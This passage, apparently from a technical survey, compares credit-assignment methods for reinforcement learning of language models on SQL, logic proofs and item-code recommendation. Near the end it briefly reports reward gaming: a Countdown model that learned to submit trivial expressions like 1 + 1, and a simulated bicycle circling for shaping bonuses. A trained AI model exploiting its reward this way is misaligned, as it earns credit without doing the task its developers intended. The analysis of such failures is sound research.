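3. It classifies the change that each added clause causes, using the same ten types.
4. It flags every clause whose change has the same type as the final difference.

In the example, adding the WHERE clause removes rows and adding the SELECT clause removes columns. The final result is missing a row, so the method flags only WHERE.

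If the query doesn't run, the method starts from the database's error message and traces the problem backwards. An ORDER BY clause may fail on a missing column because an earlier JOIN brought in the wrong table.

This procedure lists clauses that may be faulty, but it does not prove that they are. Lee and colleagues note that identifying a single faulty clause from results alone runs into the problem of deciding whether two SQL queries are equivalent, which no algorithm can solve in general. If a faulty HAVING clause removed too many rows, the method would also flag a correct WHERE clause, because that clause removes rows too.

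A filter that is too loose could escape. If the model had written `orders >= 1`, the result would have an extra row, but adding the WHERE clause would still remove rows, so the types wouldn't match. (The paper separately lists WHERE as a possible cause of extra rows, so the actual code may catch this.)

The method also flags many clauses. In the last training epoch, it flagged FROM in 82% of wrong results, JOIN in 67% and SELECT in 65%. The rates for all clause types add up to about three flagged clauses per wrong result.

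Each clause then receives a fixed reward:

| Outcome | Flagged clauses | Other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | None | +1.5 |
| Wrong result | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Query fails to run | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The training loss uses these rewards directly:

L = −E[ Σ_c Σ_(t in c) (r_c − βDₜ) · log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

Here r_c is the reward of clause c, which every token in the clause shares, and βDₜ is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The method doesn't compare queries within a group, so it needs only one query per question, and uniform groups can't occur. The model would learn something from the example query even if every other attempt at the question failed in the same way. The disadvantage is that the loss, as written, has no baseline, so a correct query gets +1.5 even on a question that the model always answers correctly.

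Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000 synthetic question-query pairs. They tested the models on Spider and BIRD, two benchmarks of questions about many databases. BIRD is the harder of the two. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query.

On BIRD, the smaller model reached 71.3%, compared with 68.9% for the best earlier reinforcement learning methods of its size. On Spider's test set, the lead was only 89.1% to 88.8%. The larger model reached 73.0% on BIRD, compared with 70.1% for the best earlier method of its size. These comparisons mix different training data and settings, so the ablation is more informative. Replacing the clause rewards with one reward for the whole query lowered the smaller model's BIRD score from 71.3% to 68.5%, or by about 43 of 1,534 questions.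 Halving or doubling the gap between flagged and other clauses changed the score by at most 0.5 points.

Lee and colleagues also ran GRPO and PPO with the same reward values applied to whole queries. Weighting their results by the number of questions at each difficulty level gives about 69.3% for both, about two points below their own method. The gap was 5.6 points on the most difficult questions (63.9% against 58.3%), but BIRD has only about 145 of these, so the difference is about eight questions.

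This is the most direct evidence for using clauses as units. The 2.8-point difference is statistically significant when the test questions are resampled, but resampling doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. It is also encouraging that even such a rough way of assigning blame helps.

### Learning to score clauses

Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPER*, train a separate model to judge clauses. It is a process reward model, meaning that it scores intermediate steps rather than finished answers. Its training data consists of pairs of clauses, one better and one worse, that follow the same partial query. The pairs come from two sources:

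- For a successful query, the method changes one element, such as a column or an operator. If the result changes, the original clause is the better one and the altered clause the worse one.
- For a failed query, the method finds the earliest clause that differs from the reference query and replaces it with the reference clause. If the repaired query runs, the reference clause is the better one. The method can then repeat this with later clauses.

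This produced more than 90,000 pairs without manual labelling. On failed queries held out from training, the 9-billion-parameter reward model picked the faulty clause first 84.5% of the time. The model it was trained from achieved 82.8% when simply prompted to find the fault. Both figures measure agreement with the automatic labels, which may be wrong.

The method also weights each pair by how close the clause's elements are to the faulty element in the query's syntax tree. But the faulty clause normally contains the faulty element itself, so the published formulas should give nearly every pair the same weight. It's therefore puzzling that removing the tree-based part reduced localization accuracy to 45.5%.

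During reinforcement learning, clause k of a well-formed response gets the reward

rₖ = λfₖ + (1 − λ) · [k is the last clause] · r_exec

where fₖ is the reward model's score, r_exec is 1 if the whole query returns the right result and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. The method then adds up the rewards from each clause to the end of the query:

Gₖ = rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + γ²rₖ₊₂ + …

It normalizes Gₖ within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and gives the result to every token in the clause.

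Suppose the reward model scores the three clauses of the example query at 0.8, 0.6 and −1.0. With no discounting (γ = 1), the rewards and returns are:

| Clause | Score | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name` | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| `FROM customers` | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| `WHERE city = 'Lyon' AND orders > 2` | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

FROM has a negative return despite its good score because the return includes the mistake in WHERE. EXPO-SQL would give FROM +0.5. One reason to include later rewards is that choosing the wrong table can make a correct filter impossible. But when the earlier clause didn't cause the later mistake, including that mistake only adds noise to the earlier clause's return.

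The formula also compares clauses by position rather than by type. If one query begins with a WITH clause, its SELECT clause comes second, so the formula compares it with the FROM clauses of other queries.

Ban and colleagues compared several rewards in GRPO, all starting from the same fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model. The table gives execution accuracy for a single answer per question:

| Training | BIRD | Spider test set |
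|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 78.7% |
| Final result only | 60.2% | 81.6% |
| Final result and token matches | 57.4% | 79.2% |
| Final result and clause scores | 63.6% | 82.6% |

The table omits Spider's development set because the reward model's training data includes queries from it. When the model wrote eight queries and chose the most common result, clause scores had a larger advantage on BIRD over the final result alone, 69.6% to 62.2%.

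The poor result for tokens is weak evidence against using them as units. The token version gives credit for a token if it matches the one at the same position in the reference query. One extra word near the start shifts every later token, so a correct query can lose most of its credit.

The comparison with the final result alone doesn't isolate the effect of the unit either, because the clause version also has a reward model trained on over 80,000 pairs, which adds information missing from the final result. The experiments don't include a version that sums the clause scores into one advantage for the whole query, which would have shown how much dividing the query into clauses contributes.

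### Different units for the plan and the query

*Thinkquel* trains a model to write a short plan before the query. The plan lists the tables and columns the query will use and outlines the steps. The model then writes the query as code for dbt, a tool that makes SQL portable between database systems.

The training method, TS-GRPO, computes two advantages for each rollout. The plan's advantage depends on its format and on how much its tables and columns overlap with those in the reference query. The SQL's advantage depends mainly on whether it runs and returns the right result, and partly on whether it follows the plan. Each advantage applies only to its own part of the response, so a well-formatted plan doesn't raise the advantage of a wrong query.

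The two parts also have different importance ratios. The SQL gets a single ratio, as in GSPO, and the plan keeps a separate ratio for each token. The paper gives these reasons:

- The main SQL rewards judge the query as a whole, which is the usual argument for GSPO.
- One wrong token can ruin a query, so changes to SQL should be cautious, and the method can use a tighter clipping range for them.
- A plan can tolerate small variations, and its rewards concern local details such as table names. Token ratios and a looser range leave more room to explore.

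Under this division, the query's result doesn't enter the plan's advantage, so a plan that names the right tables but describes the wrong calculation gets no direct penalty.

With a 14-billion-parameter model on Spider, the share of correct results rose faster during training with TS-GRPO than with GRPO or GSPO. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model and two test sets, one of 500 synthetic questions similar to the training data and one of 1,482 questions adapted from BIRD:

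| Training | Synthetic questions correct | Adapted BIRD questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.6% | 70.7% |
| GSPO | 58.2% | 73.3% |
| TS-GRPO, step 100 | 58.5% | 73.5% |
| TS-GRPO, step 250 | 61.8% | 72.3% |

On the synthetic questions, the best gain over GSPO is 3.6 points, or 18 questions. The same checkpoint does one point worse than GSPO on the BIRD questions. The paper doesn't test the separate advantages or the mixed ratios alone, so it's unclear which of the two helped on the synthetic set.

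### Steps that consult the database

Some models can run trial queries before they answer. *Every Step Counts* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each round of reasoning, trial query and database response as one action, though training skips the response because the model didn't write it. If a rollout repeats the same useless query three times and then answers correctly, GRPO gives all three repetitions positive credit.

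Their method, FineStep, gives a trial query a reward of 0 if it is invalid or repeats an earlier one, and otherwise 1 plus recall, the share of the values in the correct result that also appear in the trial result. A trial that lists everything about customers in Lyon would have full recall for the example question, because the three correct names are among the values it returns. Recall suits exploration, since a useful trial often returns more than the final answer needs. Replacing recall with precision, or with a mixture of the two, lowered the BIRD score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 68.1% to about 67%.

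FineStep passes both kinds of reward backwards. Suppose a model makes a useful trial query with a reward of 2, repeats it for a reward of 0, and then answers correctly:

- The final answer earns 3 points, 1 for format and 2 for correctness. Discounting by 0.98 per step gives 2.88 to the first trial, 2.94 to the repetition and 3 to the answer.
- Each trial's own reward is averaged with the value of the next trial. The repetition has a value of 0, and the first trial has a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

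The method normalizes each of the two sets of values over all steps in the group. A trial's advantage is the average of its two normalized values, and the answer's advantage depends only on the outcome.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and GIGPO, which also compares steps that start from the same situation. On BIRD, using the most common result from eight samples, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 68.5%, compared with 66.2% for GRPO and 68.1% for GSPO, the best alternative. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.1%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 69.2%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO. Averaged over ten measures on BIRD, Spider and three harder versions of Spider, the gain over GRPO ranged from 3.25 points for the smallest model to 1.6 for the largest.

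The ablation that comes closest to changing only the unit keeps separate advantages for each step but bases them only on the discounted outcome. With this change, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.0%, slightly below GRPO. This makes sense because the steps receive nearly the same credit (2.88, 2.94 and 3). Most of FineStep's improvement therefore seems to come from the information in the trial results, and smaller units are a way to use that information. The trained model also made only 1.22 trial queries per question when giving a single answer, so there were often few steps to divide credit between.

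### When several queries are right

A question about a database can have many correct queries, whereas the only correct answer for an item code is the reference. For example, `orders >= 2` and `orders > 1` select the same customers, and the conditions in a WHERE clause can come in any order.

The clauses of a SQL query depend on one another. Suppose a user asks for every customer's number of orders, including customers who have none. A query that uses an ordinary JOIN between customers and orders leaves out the customers without orders. Changing the JOIN to a LEFT JOIN fixes this, and so does removing the JOIN and counting the orders in a subquery inside SELECT. Because different clauses can produce the same correct result, comparing each clause with a single reference query can penalize a valid choice.

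EXPO-SQL avoids comparing text. It gives every clause +1.5 if the query returns the right result, and otherwise compares only results. CAPER is more likely to treat a valid clause as a mistake, because it compares a failed query's clauses with those of the reference, and a repair only has to run, not return the right result. If a query fails because of its SELECT clause, its valid filter `orders > 1` could become an example of a worse clause. CAPER's final reward for a correct result only partly offsets this.

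Thinkquel also scores the SQL mainly by its result, but 12% of the total reward weight is for overlap with the reference, so a plan that reaches the same result through different tables loses credit. FineStep's recall compares values rather than text, so it doesn't depend on how the query gets the data. However, a query that returns the entire customer table also has full recall, even if the model misunderstood the question.

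In *ACE-SQL* (2026), one part of the system chooses the tables and columns, and another writes the SQL. The method records which tables and columns appear in the model's queries that return the right result, gives recent successes more weight, and uses the most frequent set as the target for the first part. This target can differ from the set in the reference query. However, the choice must match the target exactly, so other valid sets still get no credit, and the method has no target until some queries succeed.

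Comparing results is also flawed, because a wrong query can return the right result by chance. If no customer in Lyon had exactly two orders, `orders > 2` would return the same result as the correct `orders >= 2`, and every clause would be rewarded.

### Steps that a proof checker can judge

In formal logic, a checker can evaluate a step without comparing it with a reference proof. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (September 2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues used this property to train models on logic problems whose premises are given in both ordinary language and formal notation. Their method, PROOF-R1, has the model write free-form analysis, then structured steps, then an answer. Each step lists the earlier statements it relies on, its conclusion and the rule of logic that connects them.

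A solver then tests whether the named statements can all be true while the conclusion is false. If that's impossible, the conclusion follows. Suppose the premises are that engineers have access to a building, managers have access, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. The step "Alex is not a manager, so Alex has no access" fails, because people who aren't managers can still have access. The step "Alex is an engineer, so Alex has access" passes. Later steps can rely only on premises and on conclusions that have passed.

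A step scores 0 if it is malformed, 0.1 if it is well-formed but doesn't follow, 0.3 if it follows but misapplies its rule or makes no progress, and 1 if it passes every check. Its verification advantage is this score minus the recent average for steps that use the same rule, which accounts for some rules being harder to apply than others.

A valid step can still be irrelevant to the answer. The method therefore traces the dependencies back from the final conclusion and marks the steps that support it. The usual group advantage for a right or wrong answer applies only to those steps. The total advantage of step t is

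Aₜ = λᵥ · (verification advantage) + λₒ · mₜ · (answer advantage)

where mₜ is 1 if the answer depends on the step and 0 otherwise, and λᵥ and λₒ are weights. If every rollout in a group gives the same answer, the second term vanishes but the first can still teach the model something.

A matrix M then converts step advantages into token advantages. It has a row for each token and a column for each step. An entry is 1 divided by the step's length if the token belongs to that step, and 0 otherwise. Consider a response with one token of analysis, a two-token step with an advantage of +0.6 and a three-token step with an advantage of −0.6:

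| Token | Entry for step 1 | Entry for step 2 | Token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each token of step 1 | 1/2 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Each token of step 2 | 0 | 1/3 | −0.2 |

As in SAPO, dividing by length prevents long steps from dominating. Unlike in SAPO, the free analysis gets no advantage at all.

Zhang and colleagues trained on ProverQA, a set of logic problems at three levels of difficulty. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method's average accuracy was 3.2 points higher than the strongest baseline's, and the share of steps that correctly applied their stated rule was 10.8 points higher. The baselines included GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and systems that call a model several times per problem. Qwen3-8B already solved almost every problem, so its accuracy hardly changed, but 94.4% of its steps correctly applied their stated rule, compared with 89.3% for the best baseline.

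The ablations on the hardest problems separate the two sources of credit:

| Version | 7B model, correct answers | 7B model, correctly applied rules | 8B model, correct answers | 8B model, correctly applied rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.9% | 19.4% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| Without step verification | 37.9% | 11.7% | 90.3% | 57.7% |
| Without tracing which steps support the answer | 41.4% | 16.7% | 89.6% | 85.7% |

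The last row is the closest to a test of the unit of action, because it removes the restriction on which steps get credit for the answer. With the restriction in place, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.5 points higher and the 8-billion-parameter model 3.0 points higher. Step verification mattered more for proof quality, especially with the larger model, which could often reach the right answer with badly justified steps.

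The step labels are also much more dependable than those for clauses. Zhang and colleagues repeated the checks with a second solver, and the two solvers agreed on all 30,934 steps for which both gave a definite result. Training only on ProverQA also improved Qwen3-8B on other problem sets. Its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9% on ProofWriter and from 88.9% to 90.9% on FOLIO, where some proofs require rules absent from training. On FOLIO, the share of steps whose conclusions followed from their stated premises also rose, from 64.5% to 82.6%.

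## Does rewarding correct parts change the goal?

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when every answer in a group is wrong. But the user wants the whole answer to be right, and a model that earns credit for parts may settle on answers that are often partly right but rarely or never completely right.

### When both rewards have the same optimum

Zheng and colleagues argue that SAPO's reward for each correct code token leaves the goal unchanged. Their proposition compares two quantities. J_out is the chance that the whole code is right, and J_match is the expected number of correct tokens. If some policy available to the model always writes the right code, the same policies maximize both. The proof is short:

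1. J_out can't exceed 1, and the always-right policy reaches 1. A policy therefore maximizes J_out only if it is right with probability 1 on every prompt.
2. A code with K tokens has at most K correct tokens, and the always-right policy reaches K. A policy therefore maximizes J_match only if all K tokens match with probability 1 on every prompt.
3. Each code names one item, so matching all K tokens is the same as naming the right item.

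The condition that such a policy exists is called realizability, and it can fail because the model isn't good enough. Suppose each answer has three tokens. One version of a model gets all three right on half the prompts and none right on the rest, while another gets exactly two right on every prompt. The second scores higher on J_match, averaging 2 correct tokens to the first's 1.5, even though it never gets a whole answer right.

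Realizability also fails when the same input can have several right answers. Two customers with identical purchase histories can buy different items next, and a model given only the history can't always be right for both, however large it is. If every history in the training data is unique, a large enough model could meet the condition by memorizing the data, but that wouldn't help with new customers. Zheng and colleagues leave the case of several acceptable next items to future work.

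The paper also considers the case without realizability, where J_match is the sum of each token's separate chance of being right and J_out is the chance that all the tokens are right together. It calls the sum an aligned refinement of exact match, partly because the sum can distinguish between two policies with the same J_out. The sum can do this, but a policy can also raise the sum while lowering J_out.

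### Three rewards, three different answers

Suppose item codes have two tokens, and customers with a certain history next buy item (1,1) with probability 0.4, (2,2) with probability 0.3 and (2,3) with probability 0.3. The table gives the expected reward for always recommending each code. Under the prefix reward, a token earns reward only if it and every token before it are correct.

| Recommended code | Exact match | Matched positions | Matched prefix |
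|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | **0.4** | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| (2,2) | 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | **0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9** |
| (2,3) | 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | **0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9** |
| (2,1) | 0 | **0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0** | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

Under exact match, (1,1) has the highest expected reward. If the reward counts matched positions, the best code is (2,1), because 2 is the most likely first token and 1 is the most likely second token, although no customer with this history buys that item. If the reward counts matched prefixes, (2,2) and (2,3) tie for best. Mixing several codes wouldn't help under any of these rewards, because the expected reward of a mixture is the average of its members' expected rewards.

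The position reward is clearly a bad guide here, since it lowers the chance of a correct answer from 40% to zero. The prefix reward lowers it only to 30%, and whether that is a mistake depends on how useful a nearly correct answer is. A shop might reasonably prefer (2,2), because 60% of these customers want something whose code begins with 2, but a nearly correct database query doesn't help someone who needs a correct one.

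If the model can choose any answer for each prompt, the conflict can't arise on a prompt where one answer is correct more than half the time. Each part of that answer is also correct more than half the time, so no other value for that part can be more likely. The same is true of each prefix. That answer therefore maximises all three expected rewards, even though no policy is always right.

Records with one correct value per field should usually meet this weaker condition. Queries can also meet it if the checker accepts every equivalent version, but they may not if the checker compares tokens with a single reference. If half the references for a question contain `orders >= 2` and half contain `orders > 1`, the incorrect `orders > 2` has as many expected token matches as either correct version. Recommendation is the hardest case, because a purchase history rarely makes one item more likely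 than all the others combined.

### An older version of the problem

Researchers faced this problem earlier in multi-label classification, where a model attaches several yes-or-no labels to one input, such as the tags on a photograph. Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing matched positions. Subset 0/1 loss is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing exact match.

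*On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives the best prediction for each loss. For Hamming loss, the best prediction consists of the most likely value of each label separately (the marginal modes). For subset 0/1 loss, it is the most likely complete combination (the joint mode). In the item example, the marginal modes are 2 and 1, and the joint mode is (1,1).

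The same difference affects how to combine several predictions. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three labels in which the most likely combination is (0,0,0), with probability 1/4, but each label is 1 with probability 9/16. If many classifiers predict combinations in these proportions, a majority vote on each label will probably produce (1,1,1), which is right with probability only 3/16. A developer who samples many records and takes the most common value of each field runs the same risk, even if training used exact match.

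These results assume that the true probabilities are known and that any prediction rule is available. A trained model has to learn from limited data, so a loss with the wrong optimum may still work better in practice. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, tested this with linear models on six datasets. One version minimized an approximation of Hamming loss by averaging the error over all labels. The other minimized an approximation of subset loss by using only the error on the worst label. The table shows how often each version got every label right:

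| Dataset | Number of labels | Trained on Hamming loss | Trained on subset loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| image | 5 | 47.1% | 39.6% |
| emotions | 6 | 28.8% | 24.0% |
| scene | 6 | 62.8% | 51.5% |
| enron | 53 | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| rcv1-subset1 | 101 | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| bibtex | 159 | 19.0% | 19.8% |

With five or six labels, training on the separate labels gave clearly more answers with every label correct. It was still slightly ahead with 53 labels and fell behind only on the two largest sets.

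Part of the explanation is that the subset loss is at most c times the Hamming loss, because an answer with any mistake has at least one of its c labels wrong. If a model gets 2% of labels wrong and each answer has five labels, at most 10% of its answers contain a mistake. With 159 labels, every answer could contain one. Wu and Zhu also found that subset loss is usually harder to reduce during training, which offsets the advantage of measuring whether the whole answer is correct.

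They prove upper bounds on the error on new data that support the same conclusion. The part of the bound on subset loss that shrinks with more data grows in proportion to c when training uses Hamming loss, but only with √c when training uses subset loss. The bounds themselves may be close to or above 1, so only their dependence on c is informative.

This is some reason to expect partial credit to help in practice for item codes with three or four tokens. But the comparison is loose, because a code token has hundreds of possible values instead of two and language models are far from linear. The subset version may also have done badly because of how it approximated the joint mode, which Wu and Zhu did not compare with other methods.

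### Later tokens depend on the prefix

Later tokens in an item code only refine earlier ones, which is a good reason for a partial-credit reward to count matching tokens only up to the first error, rather than matches at any position. The same third token can describe a small correction to a pen or to a filing cabinet, depending on the tokens before it.

Hadad, Roitman and Shapira (2026), in *Not All Branches Are Equal*, measured how similar Amazon beauty products are when their codes start with the same tokens. They gave each product a four-token code using TIGER's method and computed the cosine similarity between the products' text embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Pairs that shared only the first token averaged 0.758, pairs that shared the first two averaged 0.874, and pairs that shared the first three averaged 0.920. Pairs chosen without regard to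 their codes averaged 0.554.

A second comparison tested the later tokens on their own. Pairs that shared only the first token had an average similarity of 0.740, while pairs that shared the last three but not the first averaged 0.582, barely above that comparison's baseline of 0.570. The position reward would still give three points for matching only the last three tokens and one for matching only the first. A prefix reward would give zero points for the last three and one for the first, which fits the similarities much better.

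Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation*, use a prefix reward in addition to exact match:

R = [the item is right] + m/M + 0.3 × (ranking term)

Here m is the number of correct leading tokens and M is the length of the code. The ranking term penalizes wrong items that the model ranked highly, but only in groups that contain the right item. Without that term, the reward for a three-token code is 2 if the whole code is correct and 0.67 if only the first two tokens are.

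Yu and colleagues argue that the model can't maximize this reward through a short prefix alone, because the complete item earns separate credit. That is true when there is one right item. When there are several possible items, the extra credit makes a conflict with exact match less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the example above, (1,1) would now earn 0.4 + 0.8/2 = 0.8 and (2,2) would earn 0.3 + 0.9/2 = 0.75, so (1,1) is the better answer under both the reward and exact match. If the probabilities of (1,1), (2,2) and (2,3) were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, then (1,1) would still earn 0.8, but (2,2) would earn 0.35 + 0.95/2 = 0.825, even though (1,1) is more likely to be an exact match.

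A smaller weight on partial credit limits how much accuracy can be lost. If prefixes earn at most w, choosing the code with the highest total reward instead of the one most likely to be right lowers the probability of a correct answer by at most w. With w = 0.1, the loss is at most ten percentage points.

GRPO partly undoes this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group with no complete success, only partial credit varies, and the division cancels its weight w, so the updates from that group are nearly the same size for w = 0.01 as for w = 1. Methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as RLOO, preserve the effect of the weight.

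The experiments measured how often the exact item appeared in the top five, so they can show whether prefix credit harmed the real goal. Yu and colleagues' full method also completes some rollouts from a correct prefix and adds a supervised loss, but one ablation removes only the prefix reward:

| Model and category | Baseline GRPO | Full method without prefix reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
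| 1.5 billion parameters, industrial | 0.1321 | 0.138 | 0.1421 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, office | 0.1420 | 0.155 | 0.1639 |
| 3 billion parameters, industrial | 0.1334 | 0.143 | 0.1476 |
| 3 billion parameters, office | 0.1313 | 0.158 | 0.1683 |

Adding the prefix reward raised the score in all four settings and accounted for roughly 30% to 40% of the gain over GRPO. It also improved the other two measures, top-ten hit rate and top-five NDCG, in every setting. Each result comes from one training run, and the gains on industrial goods amount to only about 20 of 4,533 customers. Still, these results show no sign that the prefix reward led the model away from complete answers.

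Results on an internal dataset at Meta, where items have four-token codes, are more mixed. At least one of the top 20 candidates had the right first token for 54.2% of prompts with the full method, up from 47.2% with GRPO. At least one had the complete code right for only 4.7% of prompts, up from 4.2%. So much of what the model learned was about the broad type of item. The prefix reward may have contributed to this, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

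### Partial credit on Countdown

Partial credit can change the model that training produces even when it leaves the optimum unchanged. A small student project tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, the answer (35 + 19) − 44 is wrong, but changing the minus to a plus makes it right.

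The project represented each answer as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and numbers at the ends. A solver listed every valid solution, and the reward depended on the distance d from the answer's tree to the nearest one:

- A correct answer earned 1.
- A wrong answer that used the given numbers earned 0.1 + 0.5 × e^(−d/2), which is about 0.40 for one wrong operator.
- An answer that the parser couldn't read earned 0.

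This reward compares each answer with the nearest valid solution, so an answer isn't penalized for differing from one particular reference. A correct answer also always gets a higher reward than any wrong one. For a model that can solve every puzzle, the goal is therefore in principle the same as under exact match.

The project trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters using RLOO. The baseline gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a readable wrong one. The table shows the share of 50 test puzzles solved with one attempt, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts:

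| Training | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 75.6% |
| Without partial credit | 57.8% | 72.7% |
| With partial credit | 54.0% | 77.4% |

The model trained with partial credit did worse than the model trained without it when given one attempt, but better when given many. The model trained without partial credit found fewer solutions in 16 attempts than it had before reinforcement learning, probably because its attempts had become too similar. The model trained with partial credit tried more different equations but made more arithmetic mistakes. It could be useful when a checker can pick out a correct attempt, but a user who receives a single answer would prefer the other model.

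The result is only suggestive because it comes from one training run for each reward. On another 400 puzzles, the difference with one attempt almost disappeared (28.6% without partial credit and 28.1% with it), but the model trained with partial credit still led by about 3.8 percentage points with 16 attempts. In a harder version with five numbers, that model solved 1.0% of puzzles in one attempt, compared with 0.2% for the baseline and 0.4% before reinforcement learning.

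An early version of the reward changed the goal more obviously, by giving structural credit to expressions that didn't use the given numbers. The model learned to submit trivial ones such as 1 + 1, and the project fixed this by requiring the right numbers. Tree distance can also be a poor measure of progress. For example, (35 + 19) − 44 is one operator away from a solution but equals 10.

### Keeping exact match as the goal

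One way to reduce the conflict is to allow only codes that match real items, as SAPO does with a prefix tree. This rules out more than 99.9% of the possible codes for its office catalogue.

In the worked example, the prefix tree would block (2,1) if no item had that code. The best remaining codes under the position reward would be (2,2) and (2,3), with 0.9 expected matches each, against 0.8 for (1,1). The model would recommend a real item, but still not the most likely one. If (2,1) is the code of a real item that these customers don't buy, the prefix tree has no effect.

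Potential-based shaping is a more general solution. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policies are best. Klassen's (2016) slides about their work, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. If each step in the right direction earns a bonus and there is no penalty for riding away, the agent can earn more reward by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle did circle its starting point for this reason.

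The solution is to assign every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add this reward to each move from state s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting (discount factor γ = 1), the agent now gains potential by approaching the goal and loses the same amount by moving away, so a full circle gives it no net gain.

For a written answer, the intermediate terms then cancel when we add up the rewards:

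[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s_last)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the potential at the end is always zero, shaping changes every answer's total reward by the same amount, so the best answer stays the best. More generally, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. This holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the task, shaping has to take this form to guarantee the same optimum.

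For item codes, the potential could be the number of correct leading tokens. If the target is 12-200-7, the rewards are:

| Code | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Exact match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-200-7 | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 1 |
| 12-200-31 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90-4-118 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step subtracts the credit given for the first two tokens, because the potential must return to zero. Ordinary prefix rewards, including Yu and colleagues', don't subtract the credit when an answer is nearly correct, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

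The same cancellation removes most of the benefit for GRPO. If GRPO adds up the rewards in each rollout, the totals equal the exact-match rewards, and a group with no complete success still produces no update. Giving each token the sum of rewards from its position onward doesn't solve this. After the prefix 12, the second token of every wrong code gets a sum of −1, whether that token is right or not.

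Some reinforcement learning algorithms store an estimate of each action's value and improve it over time. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding potential-based rewards to these algorithms produces the same updates as starting with different estimates. Shaping therefore gives them better starting estimates without changing what they eventually learn. GRPO stores no value estimates, so shaping can't help it in this way.

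An algorithm could instead give each token only its own immediate shaping reward. If the potential were the true value of each partial answer, that reward would equal the token's advantage, V(s′) − V(s). But if the potential is the number of correct leading tokens, the reward can again favor a token that rules out the most likely item. In the worked example, choosing 2 as the first token would earn 0.6 on average and choosing 1 would earn only 0.4, even though the most likely item is (1,1).

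A simpler option is to start with partial credit and finish with the exact-match reward. Partial credit could help the model produce its first complete answers, and the last stage would then optimize what the user wants. The developer would have to switch before the model settled on the wrong code, because exact match can reinforce only answers that the model still samples. If the first stage reduced the chance of writing (1,1) to 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups of eight answers would contain it, compared with about 57% if the chance were 10%. SAPO and the method from Yu and colleagues each use the same reward formula throughout reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how well such a switch would work.

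## Can credit for one field reach the reasoning behind it?

Partial credit helps only if it reaches the text that made each part right or wrong. In a record, the digits of the weight clearly belong to the weight field, but most of what the model writes is reasoning, which the checker doesn't score. In one training example for AnchorCredit, the method that Li and colleagues built for product records, the model writes fourteen sentences about a pair of earbuds and then a record of five numbers. The scores show that the dimensions are wrong, but not which sentences led to the mistake.

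### Three fields and one advantage

Suppose a group has four rollouts and the checker marks weight, dimensions and foldability simply as right or wrong. The fields count for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of the total reward, as in AnchorCredit. The numbers in brackets are the advantages each field would have if GRPO compared that field alone:

| Rollout | Weight | Dimensions | Foldability | Total reward | Shared advantage |
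|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong (−1) | wrong (−1) | right (+1) | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| B | right (+1) | right (+1) | wrong (−1) | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| C | right (+1) | wrong (−1) | wrong (−1) | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| D | wrong (−1) | right (+1) | right (+1) | 0.6 | +0.45 |

Rollout A is the case described earlier, in which a correct foldability answer gets a negative push. Rollout B gives the wrong foldability answer and gets the largest positive push.

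As with any broadcast reward, these errors average out over many groups. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the update for token t is

Σₖ ωₖAᵏ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

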